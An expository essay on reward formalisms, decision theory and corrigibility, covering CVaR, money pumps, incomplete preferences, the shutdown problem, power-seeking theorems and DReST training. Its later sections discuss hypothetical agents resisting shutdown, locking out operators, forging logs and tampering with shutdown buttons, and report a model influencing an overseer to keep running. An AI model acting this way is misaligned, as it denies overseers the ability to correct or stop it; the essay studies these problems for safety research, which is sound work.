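With the last instruction, a small change in the policy can make its value jump. An agent that takes an action with probability 0.001 on every step of an endless run is certain to take it eventually, while an agent that takes it with probability 0 never will. A temporal logic formula therefore assigns the two policies values of 1 and 0. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent takes the action, with a discount of 0.9, assigns them values of about 0.01 and 0. Regularized reward can also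 penalize randomness. It can rank two deterministic policies equally and a coin toss between them lower, whereas a trajectory utility always ranks the coin toss between the two or level with both.

These comparisons cover only finite environments and stationary policies, which Subramani and colleagues chose because common algorithms produce them. If policies may depend on history, their proofs that one formalism can't express another still hold, but some of their proofs that one can express another don't. For stationary policies, the average discounted number of visits to each transition determines the distribution of trajectories. This is no longer true if a robot can toss a coin and remember the result. Tossing a coin to choose between the two acceptable two-floor policies gives the same average visits as tossing one to choose between the two unacceptable policies, yet a reward machine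 can score the two mixtures differently.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove their claims about expressiveness but only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability for later work.

Abel and Ho take a first step towards that comparison with a table of eleven "goal languages". It shows what each language can express relative to per-step reward and what it makes easy to compute, including whether it supports dynamic programming. The table lists average reward as more expressive and suitable for dynamic programming, and strict priority as more expressive but unsuitable. Satisficing (aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one) is also listed as more expressive, but its suitability is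 unknown.

The table suggests that a designer can sometimes gain expressiveness without losing the standard algorithms. But average reward also loses some expressiveness. Subramani and colleagues prove that it cannot distinguish policies by their early steps.

### Tail risk

Some objectives about distributions turn out to be easier to optimize than their violations of the axioms suggest. An operator who worries about bad days might care about the average return in the worst tenth of runs. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level τ of 0.1. The general formula is

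CVaR = (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the return at the t-th quantile, so q(0.5) is the median.

CVaR is not the expected value of any utility. At a level of ½, a certain return of 2 has a CVaR of 2, and a coin toss between 0 and 10 has a CVaR of 0. If the agent first has an even chance of getting 100 instead in both cases, the worst half of runs is every run without the 100, so the CVaRs become 2 and 5. Adding the same chance of the same prize to both options has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility.

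An agent can still maximize CVaR if it tracks its return so far. Suppose it first receives 0 or 2 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability.

| Policy | Average return | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 2 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gamble only after receiving 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Gamble only after receiving 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

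The agent should gamble only if it has been unlucky. If it can't remember the first reward, the worst half of its outcomes averages 1 no matter how often it gambles.

To find the best policy, the designer can use an equivalent formula for CVaR:

max over b of [b − (1/τ) × average shortfall below b]

The shortfall is b − G if the return G is less than the benchmark b, and 0 otherwise. For any fixed b, minimizing the average shortfall is an ordinary expected-utility problem. In the example, the best benchmark is 3. After a first reward of 0, the shortfall is 2 with the certain reward and averages 1.5 with the gamble, so the agent should take the gamble. After a first reward of 2, the shortfall is 0 with the certain reward and averages 0.5 with the gamble, so the agent should take the certain reward. The average shortfall under this policy is 0.75, and the formula gives 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

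Bäuerle and Ott introduced this approach in 2011. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend it to a wider range of objectives. They add to the state a running total called the stock. For CVaR it starts at −b, so in the example it is −3 at first, and still −3 after a reward of 0 but −1 after a reward of 2. With discounting, a reward of r changes the stock from c to

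c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units.

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the expected return. The distributional version stores the whole distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock. For every action, it combines the possible rewards with the distributions stored for the next states. It then keeps the action whose resulting distribution scores best on the objective, and repeats.

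Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this works for finite runs under two conditions. First, if one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not change how distributions rank. If either condition fails, choosing the best action at each step can lead to a suboptimal policy. For endless discounted runs, they also require that a distribution's score change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution.

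| Objective | Finite run, no discount | Finite run, discounted | Endless run, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest probability of exceeding a threshold | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
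| Other expected utilities | Yes | Some | Some |

A 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues shows that, without the stock, distributional dynamic programming can optimize only linear and exponential utilities in finite, undiscounted runs. CVaR itself fails the first condition, as the example with the prize of 100 shows. The table includes it only because the designer can optimize the shortfall for each benchmark and then search over benchmarks. Ávila Pires and colleagues give some examples of objectives beyond expected utility that the method can optimize directly in finite runs. It is not known whether the method can do this for any such objective in endless discounted runs.

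The threshold objective shows how looking only one step ahead can fail in an endless run. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or finish for a reward of 1, and its objective is to maximize the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability, because finishing later still gives a return above 0. An algorithm that looks one step ahead may therefore select waiting every time, so the agent never finishes.

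The stock also lets one trained agent pursue different targets. If each apple gives a reward of 1 and the objective is to end with a stock of 0, the agent collects three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural-network version on the video game Pong, and a single agent could reach different chosen scores depending on its initial stock.

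A running total is also enough memory for any objective that depends only on the distribution of returns, including the variance penalty, at least in finite environments with fixed-length runs and rewards that don't depend on chance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that for any history-dependent policy, some policy that uses only the state, the step number and the total so far has exactly the same distribution of returns. The new policy takes each action as often as the original does, on average, across histories that share those three values. Policies that ignore the total can miss the right distribution by a wide margin, even in runs of only three steps.

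With ten states, two actions and 11 steps, there may be about 10 trillion possible totals. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of θ, which shifts the distribution of totals by at most θ times the number of steps. Over 100 steps with θ at 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 and there are only about 100,000 possible totals.

Memory therefore lets the agent carry out the best policy, but it doesn't turn CVaR into a per-step reward that ranks every policy correctly. In the earlier example, the policy of never gambling and the policy of gambling only after receiving 2 both have a CVaR of 1, but with the benchmark fixed at 3, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5. The best benchmark also depends on the environment, so the designer has to search for it again if the rewards or probabilities change.

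### Restating the objective as a utility

A defender of trajectory utilities can reply that rationality requires independence, so an objective that violates it needs correcting, not a more expressive formalism. Subramani and colleagues raise this reply themselves. They assume that preferences between policies depend only on trajectory distributions and that only finitely many trajectories are possible, so any ordering that a trajectory utility can't express must violate independence or continuity. They write that if both axioms are sound, one might wonder whether there is much to gain from anything more expressive.

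The reply is convincing for the variance penalty. With a penalty of 3, the agent turns down a free coin toss that pays 1 or nothing, and it is hard to see why any operator would want that. An operator who dislikes risk can instead use a concave utility of the total return, which never rejects a free chance of gain.

For an expected budget, the reply works if the operator is thinking of many actual runs. Suppose 1,000 robots each face the choice between L and R, and the operator wants their total damage to stay within 1,000 units. Whether one robot may choose LL depends on what the others do, so preferences over a single robot's runs needn't satisfy independence. But the operator can treat the fleet's behaviour as one outcome and subtract a large penalty from its utility if total damage exceeds the limit. This utility satisfies all four vNM axioms, and adding the fleet's running damage total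 to the state lets it be written as a per-step reward.

The reply is less convincing if the limit comes from outside, such as a regulator's maximum probability of failure for a single launch. The operator may have no view on the monetary cost of a failure, which a utility requires. In the example with L and R, a price of 4 per unit of damage leads the agent to choose LR. If L paid twice as much, the same price would lead it to choose LL and break the limit, whereas an agent with the original instruction would still choose LR. A defender of independence would say that the operator should accept more damage when the pay is better. That is reasonable if the limit was a rough guess at a good trade-off, but not if the operator has no authority to change it.

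## Whether a rational agent may let the past decide

Asking an operator to restate an objective as a utility relies on the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defended the axiom only by appealing to intuition, using the example of a coin that has landed but is still hidden. Decision theorists have a more ambitious defence, which derives the axiom from a rule about how to choose once the coin is visible.

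Separability is the rule that, at every point, an agent should choose by what can still happen, as if the decision began there. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows the rule's appeal. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed for another $93.85, because the difference seems small. He realizes his mistake when he reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

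Per-step reward assumes separability, because the Bellman equation ranks actions only by what they lead to from the current state. If rationality requires separability, an agent loses nothing by ignoring the past, provided its state describes everything that matters about the future.

### From separability to independence

Peter Hammond, an economist, first gave the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He represents a decision as a tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Besides separability, he requires that the shape of the tree make no difference. If two trees offer the same consequences, the agent's choices must lead to the same ones in both. Hammond calls this requirement consequentialism, though it isn't the ethical theory of that name.

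An agent that prefers A to B faces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between A and B, and if it lands tails, the agent gets C. By separability the agent takes A after heads, so it gets an even chance of A or C. In a second decision tree, the agent must commit to A or B before the toss, and still gets C after tails. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent must commit to A. It therefore prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, as the independence axiom requires.

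### A lottery in two stages

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, discusses a version in two stages. The lottery has 100 tickets. In a generous version, tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million, and in a stingy version they pay nothing. In both, tickets 90 to 100 give the player a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Before the draw, the player's plans amount to these lotteries:

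| Version | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing |
| Stingy | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people would rather take the million in the generous version and gamble in the stingy one. No utility function for money fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x, then the first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x is below 1.1. The second requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x is above 1.1.

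Suppose the player first learns only whether her ticket is above 89. If it is, she faces the same choice in both versions, between $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Separability requires the same decision in both, so she has to abandon one of her plans. If she takes the million, then in the stingy version she ends up with the 11% chance of $1 million that she rejected at the start.

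A player who foresees this would pay a small fee before the draw, say $1, to bind herself to gambling. Whatever ticket she draws, she ends up $1 poorer than if she had kept the dollar and gambled anyway. Hammond would blame her preferences, since a player who obeys independence has no reason to pay.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, blames separability instead. A player who has come through an 89% risk of winning nothing has borne that risk. In words that Thoma quotes, the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still affect what is best for her now. Machina's player takes the million in the generous version and gambles in the stingy one, and she never acts against her preferences.

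Edward McClennen recommended the same behaviour for a different reason in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. What he calls a resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and then carries it out. A resolute player may well find the million more attractive when she looks only ahead, but in the stingy version she gambles because that was her plan.

| Player | Generous version | Stingy version | Pays the fee? |
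|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility, x below 1.1 | Takes the million | Takes the million | No |
| Maximizes expected utility, x above 1.1 | Gambles | Gambles | No |
| Has Allais's preferences, looks only ahead | Takes the million | Takes the million, against her plan | Yes |
| Has Allais's preferences, follows Machina or McClennen | Takes the million | Gambles | No |

The last player has to remember what the other tickets would have paid, or the plan she made because of it. A record of what has happened to her wouldn't distinguish the two versions, because in both she has won nothing yet and knows only that her ticket is above 89. The memory takes one bit, and a designer who adds that bit to the state can write a per-step reward that makes her policy optimal.

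### Which preferences count

Thoma argues that Hammond's two requirements depend on different views of what the player is trying to achieve, and that neither view supports both. On one view, her ends are the prospects she most prefers among those still open to her. Taking the million then serves her ends, and it doesn't matter that she once planned otherwise. On the other view, her preferences between the original prospects remain the standard for her choices throughout. She should then gamble in the stingy version, and she doesn't have to consider only what lies ahead.

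The fee is stronger evidence that the player who pays it is irrational, since she loses a dollar whatever happens. But Thoma points out that a sure loss is irrational only if outcomes alone count as ends, and can be rational if attitudes to prospects count too. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add free extra candy for one of them, to keep their prospects equal.

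Judging the player by outcomes alone also lets her avoid the sure loss without changing her preferences. A person who wants only cookies can reasonably either keep 40 cookies or stake them on a coin toss for 100, because a desire for cookies doesn't settle how much risk to take. Likewise, the player may either take the million or gamble at the second stage, so she can keep her dollar and gamble.

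The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends her differently, arguing that gambling without the fee was never available to her because she knew she would take the million when the time came. Thoma replies that it was unavailable only because she always follows her latest preferences, and that doing so needs to be justified.

Thoma's argument rebuts Hammond's. Hammond has to show that only agents who satisfy independence avoid the loss, but agents who keep to a plan avoid it too. Thoma's argument doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt Allais's preferences, however. Separability is easier to give up for a trained agent than for a person, who can ask at the second stage why she should defer to her earlier self. An operator ranks policies before the run begins and wants the agent to carry out the highest-ranked one.

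### Options the agent turned down

Arguments for completeness also rely on sure losses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends each vNM axiom by describing how an agent that violates it trades itself into a worse position. For completeness, the agent has a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers either option nor is indifferent between them.

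Suppose the can-collecting robot's operator prefers more cans to fewer but can't compare cans with a bag of waste paper. The robot has 11 cans, and somebody offers to swap them for the bag. Since neither is better, the robot may accept. If it is then offered 10 cans for the bag, it may accept for the same reason, and it ends up with one can fewer than it started with. If the operator were instead indifferent between 10 cans and the bag, 11 cans would be better than the bag, and the robot would refuse the first swap.

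In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that these preferences don't force the robot to make both swaps. He proposes that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it turned down earlier, a rule that blocks every trap of this kind. After giving up 11 cans, the robot may keep the bag but may not take 10 cans.

To follow it, the robot needs a record of what it has turned down. A robot that found the bag in a corridor may swap it for 10 cans, but a robot that gave up 11 cans for the bag may not, even though both hold the same bag and face the same offer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the assumption of separability as the weak point in Gustafsson's arguments, because it treats the 11 cans as irrelevant. The record can be short, since for cans the robot only has to store the largest number it has turned down.

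Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows all the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. Everything the agent could reach by turning down X would be worse than X, so an agent with foresight would have chosen X.

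If the robot lacks foresight, the rule can leave it with no permissible option. It might give up 11 cans for the bag, lose the bag unexpectedly and then have to choose between 9 cans and 10. Thornley attributes losses like this to ignorance rather than to incomplete preferences.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent chooses any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not worse, at an earlier point, than another plan that is acceptable now. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. He also shows that a similar rule without the reference to earlier points can fail, even if the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end.

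Hammond's 2022 paper nevertheless derives completeness by defining preference through choice. If an agent may choose Y from a pair, it counts as liking Y at least as much as the alternative. Since the agent has to choose something, its preferences are complete by definition, and a gap appears as a failure of transitivity instead. For example, the robot may choose 10 cans over the bag, and the bag over 11 cans, but not 10 cans over 11.

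Hammond's requirements exclude that pattern too. If the robot first decides whether to keep 11 cans and then chooses between the bag and 10 cans, separability allows it to end up with 10 cans. If it first decides whether to take the bag and then chooses between 11 cans and 10, it never ends up with 10. The possible outcomes therefore depend on the shape of the tree, which violates consequentialism. Under Thornley's rule, the robot ends up with either 11 cans or the bag in both trees. Like McClennen's player, the robot then satisfies consequentialism by giving up separability.

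### Whether the gaps survive

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that such an agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. He thinks the agent's actual behaviour matters more for safety than the other plans it could have chosen. His objection is important because *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) relies on preferential gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

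Petersen replies that choosing an option doesn't reveal a preference for it. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but on another day the same mule might go to the water.

Wentworth's description fits a single run in which the robot knows all its options. If it swaps 11 cans for the bag and keeps the bag, a complete ranking with the bag on top explains everything it does. Improving one of the offers can show whether the robot's preferences are complete. If they are, and it sometimes takes 12 cans and sometimes takes the bag, it must be indifferent between them, so it will always take 13 cans over the bag, whereas a robot with a gap in its preferences may still take the bag.

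But unexpected offers can narrow the robot's choices. After it has given up 11 cans, it has to keep the bag when someone offers 10 cans, even though it can't compare the two. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it for cases without chance events, assuming that preference and comparability are transitive. If the agent can compare options only when they belong to the same group, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. With cans and paper, the robot can always choose freely between the largest offer of cans and the largest offer of paper.

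Wentworth also suspects that an agent with two incomparable concerns would commit itself in advance to trading one for the other. Suppose a coin toss decides which swap the robot can make. After heads it can give up one can for three bags, and after tails one bag for three cans. Neither swap on its own is better than refusing it. But a robot that plans to make whichever swap comes up gains one can and one bag on average, so refusing both is a mistake if the operator wants more of each.

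Petersen's results imply that his agent would avoid that mistake. It could still plan to swap only after tails, which on average gains 1.5 cans and loses half a bag. The agent is therefore under some pressure to act as if cans and paper had an exchange rate, but many rates are compatible with its preferences.

### What an agent values and how it chooses

People often confuse two questions about the past. One is whether it may affect what an agent values. Neither the vNM axioms nor Hammond's argument rules this out, because an outcome can include the whole course of events. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an agent that cares about not having been the first to defect in a repeated game. Another example is the logarithmic utility that makes an agent gamble only after a good start. This utility violates only Bowling and colleagues' temporal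 indifference.

A separate question is whether the past may change an agent's choice between the same possible futures when the description of each outcome already includes everything the agent cares about. The lottery and robot examples meet this condition, because a million dollars is worth the same to the lottery player in both versions, and the robot's operator values 10 cans the same whatever the robot turned down to get them. Separability rules out such a change, but Machina, McClennen and Thornley allow it.

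Redescribing the outcomes can turn a case of this kind into a matter of what the agent values. The player might find it more disappointing to win nothing in the generous version, where 99 or 100 of the tickets win. If $5 million has a utility of 2 and the disappointment lowers the utility of winning nothing from 0 to −10, gambling in the generous version has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.99, slightly less than the utility of 1 from taking the million. In the stingy version, gambling still has the higher expected utility, 0.2 compared with 0.11. Her choices now satisfy both independence and separability.

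As with the guest and the last apple, this explanation works only if the player really cares about the difference. Thoma notes that we can also imagine a player who cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences.

Proofs have settled part of the dispute. Separability and consequentialism together imply independence, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by following a rule that refers to options it has declined. So not every capable agent has to maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that rational agency doesn't require maximizing expected utility.

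Experiments could determine whether a particular trained agent behaves as these theories describe. A tester could make the same offer after different histories to see whether the agent's choice depends on what it turned down earlier. The tester could then add one can at a time to see whether the agent's preferential gaps remain.

Neither proofs nor experiments can decide whether a risk that came to nothing is worth caring about. Machina's player loses no money by caring, so no series of trades can show that she is mistaken. She can only compare the two versions of the lottery, notice that the remaining choice is the same, and ask herself whether she still wants to choose differently. Savage's first answers to Allais's choices violated independence, and on reflection he decided that he had made an error, like the man with the car radio. An operator with a limit on average damage might reflect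 just as carefully and decide to keep the limit.

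## Whether preferences over the course of events make agents safer

A rational agent may care about how events unfold as well as how they end, but that doesn't settle whether such preferences make it safer. Most of the debate concerns agents that people may need to switch off or correct. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people do this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent also avoids deceiving its programmers, tends to repair its safety mechanisms, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

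### Why the ending may not be enough

Suppose the can-collecting robot cares only about how many cans are in the bin at midnight. If its operator switches it off at noon, the bin will hold fewer cans, so the robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Many other goals about the state of the world at midnight would give it the same reason. A corrigible agent therefore seems to need preferences about something besides the final state, such as whether people stay in charge along the way.

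One proposed agent gives each plan two scores, one for its result and one for how well the plan fits the idea that people stay in charge. For example, a robot of this kind might have to choose between obeying its operator and locking the operator out of the control room until 11 p.m.

| Plan | Cans | People in charge at midnight | People in charge all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50 | Yes | Yes |
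| Lock the operator out until 11 p.m. | 90 | Yes | No |

A bonus of 100 for people being in charge at midnight doesn't affect the robot's choice, because both plans earn it. A bonus of 100 for people being in charge all day makes obeying the better plan, with a score of 150 against 90. The robot can still plan ahead to collect cans, much as people pursue long careers while caring about keeping their promises.

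Calling this a preference over trajectories is misleading, because a trajectory includes its final state. A robot that cares only about how things stand at midnight therefore has a preference over trajectories too. The argument requires a preference that is not only about future states. Even this distinction is blurred, because the final state may include records of what happened. If the building keeps a perfect log, a robot that cares about what the log contains at midnight in effect cares about the whole day. But if the robot can edit the log, it has a reason to lock the operator out and then forge the entry.

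The proposal doesn't settle how the robot learns what it means for people to stay in charge, which is the hardest part. A learned concept may fail in situations unlike any in training, and a robot that searches widely for high-scoring plans may find ones that score highly because the concept is wrong about them.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility

Letting utility depend on the whole history does not by itself make an agent safer, because any behaviour is optimal under some utility function of this kind. One such function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. A robot that drives in circles until its battery dies and a robot that destroys its own off switch can both be maximizing utility in this sense. We therefore cannot predict what an agent will do if we know only that it maximizes some utility over histories.

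This objection is correct, but corrigible behaviour must also maximize some utility function over histories, so an agent can maximize utility and still be corrigible. Whether preferences over histories make agents safer depends on which histories the agents prefer, whether a designer can specify those preferences and whether training produces them.

Soares and colleagues (2015) defined utility over the complete history of a short scenario in which an agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Suppose a history is worth 90 if nobody presses the button, 50 if someone presses it and the agent stops, and 0 if someone presses it and the agent carries on. The agent will stop if someone presses the button, but it has a reason to prevent them from pressing it in the first place. Raising the 50 to 90 removes this reason. However, Thornley, Roman and colleagues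 (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an agent corrected in this way acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep itself able to shut down safely.

Part of the difficulty is that the operator wants the button to work even if nobody ever presses it, and if nobody does, the trajectory can be the same whether the wire behind the button is broken or intact. A history can still record what the robot did to the wire. The designer can therefore assign a utility of 0 to every run in which the robot disables the button, which takes only one bit of memory to track. But the robot could also talk the operator out of pressing the button, or build a second robot that has no button, and the designer would have to anticipate these cases too.

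Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by Thornley that shows where a preference about history could help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses an agent's shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If carrying on is worth 90 and stopping is worth 50, then leaving the button alone is worth 70, lowering the chance is worth 86 and raising it is worth 54, so the agent lowers it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to influence the button. An agent that dislikes tampering with the button violates this assumption.

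Thornley argues it would be hard to train an agent to have this dislike. Thorstad replies that an agent may not need that training if it already cares about what people want. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, which gives such an agent its own reason to stop. This reply is convincing for an agent with roughly the right goals, but the shutdown button matters most when the goals are wrong.

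### What the power-seeking theorems count

Some critics go further and think that preferences over trajectories make an agent more likely to seek power. They rely on research that began with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power over their environment. For most reward functions, some optimal policy stays alive and keeps its options open. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory to agents that are not even approximately optimal.

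The 2021 theorem concerns reward functions on states. A small example shows what changes when utility depends on more than the current state. A robot in a corridor between two rooms first decides whether to cut the power to its wheels, then gives ten commands, each "left" or "right". With the power on, each command takes it to the room on that side. With the power off, it keeps giving commands but stays in the corridor. Suppose every outcome gets a random utility from the same continuous distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

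| Utility depends on | Outcomes with power on | Outcomes with power off | Chance that power on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot ends up | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Everything the robot sees | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Everything the robot sees and does | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

The critics are therefore right about preferences over sequences of observations, which favour keeping power much more strongly than preferences over final states do. But they are wrong about preferences over full trajectories, which include actions, because random preferences of that kind don't favour power at all in this example.

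However, nobody chooses an agent's goals at random. A typical random utility function over everything the robot sees is a list of 1,025 unrelated numbers, and neither a designer nor a training process is likely to produce one.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar made a closer connection to training. As Thorstad explains, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation. If we swap its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the resulting function fits the training equally well. If the discount is close enough to 1, this second function no longer favours shutdown. With more such states, there are more of these alternative functions, so the agent is less likely to learn to prefer shutdown.

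Thorstad rejects the assumption because agents generalize from what they have learned. An AI model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much because an agent's options can't always be ranked. The theorems are a good reason not to leave preferences over histories to chance, but they aren't evidence against a particular preference that a designer has chosen.

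### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes agents that prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A can-collecting robot that satisfies POST would prefer 30 cans to 20 if it shuts down at 3 p.m. either way, but it would have no preference between shutting down at 3 p.m. with 30 cans and at 6 p.m. with 60.

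Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them. The robot prefers 30 cans at 3 p.m. to 20 cans at 3 p.m., but lacks a preference between either of these and 60 cans at 6 p.m. This is therefore a preferential gap and not indifference, as with cans and waste paper. The robot's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function over trajectories can represent them. An agent with such gaps can still avoid sure losses if it remembers which options it has turned down.

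In practice, an agent can seldom choose exactly when it will shut down, because every plan leaves some chance of an early or a late end. The property that matters for safety is then neutrality, which means that the agent never pays a cost to make one length more likely than another. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 study of the proposal, gives an example in which a model has to draft a speech:

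| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Work to delay shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score delays shutdown. A neutral agent doesn't change the timing, because delaying makes the speech worse no matter when shutdown comes.

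POST implies neutrality only under further assumptions. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that satisfies POST but not neutrality to someone who chooses to decide something by coin toss, then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from capable agents. They also assume that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. If an agent could delay shutdown without any downside, neutrality wouldn't stop it.

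### A reward that falls with repetition

To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the run. It plays many rounds in the same grid, and a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current round, N is the number of earlier rounds that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, prevents long runs from paying more just because they offer more coins.

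Suppose λ is 0.9, each run can be either short or long, and the agent has chosen a long run in each of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh round, a long run earns 0.59 times the normal reward, and a short run earns 1.69 times the normal reward.

The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. If it always collects as many coins as possible, choosing the same length in both of two rounds gets a total reward of 1 + 0.949 = 1.949. Choosing the length by a fair coin toss each round gets 2.001 on average, because half the time the lengths differ and the second round gives 1.054. Thornley and colleagues prove that over two or more rounds, every optimal policy chooses all the lengths with equal probability and collects as many coins as it can at each length.

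DReST is non-Markovian relative to what the agent observes, because its reward depends on choices in earlier rounds. Augmenting the state with counts of those choices would make it an ordinary per-step reward. But an agent that could see the counts would do best by always choosing the length it had used least, so it would not learn to choose randomly, as DReST intends. The designer therefore has to withhold this memory from the agent, whereas in most of the earlier examples the agent needed more memory to behave as its designer wanted.

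### What the trained agents did

The experiments score agents on neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choices between lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, so with two lengths it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The usefulness score is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues began with agents that used a table of values in several small grids, and the first row of the results table below covers one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in unfamiliar grids. The later version of that study fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about shorter and longer tasks, and compared each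 model before and after DReST training.

| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of values | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The networks trained with DReST were less useful than the others in the training grids but more useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped them from fitting the training grids too closely.

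The designer doesn't need to know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues left it out in a grid with a coin worth 1 on one route and a coin of another value on the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for all values of the second coin from 0.1 to 10, so the less common length had a probability of at least 11%.

These results show that DReST can teach agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths. It is harder to tell whether it also makes them accept shutdown. In an early test, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the chance to influence a human overseer to keep running. It did so in 91% of cases with ordinary training and 47% with DReST. But a model that had only learned to choose at random would do so about half the time, so the test is weak evidence of neutrality.

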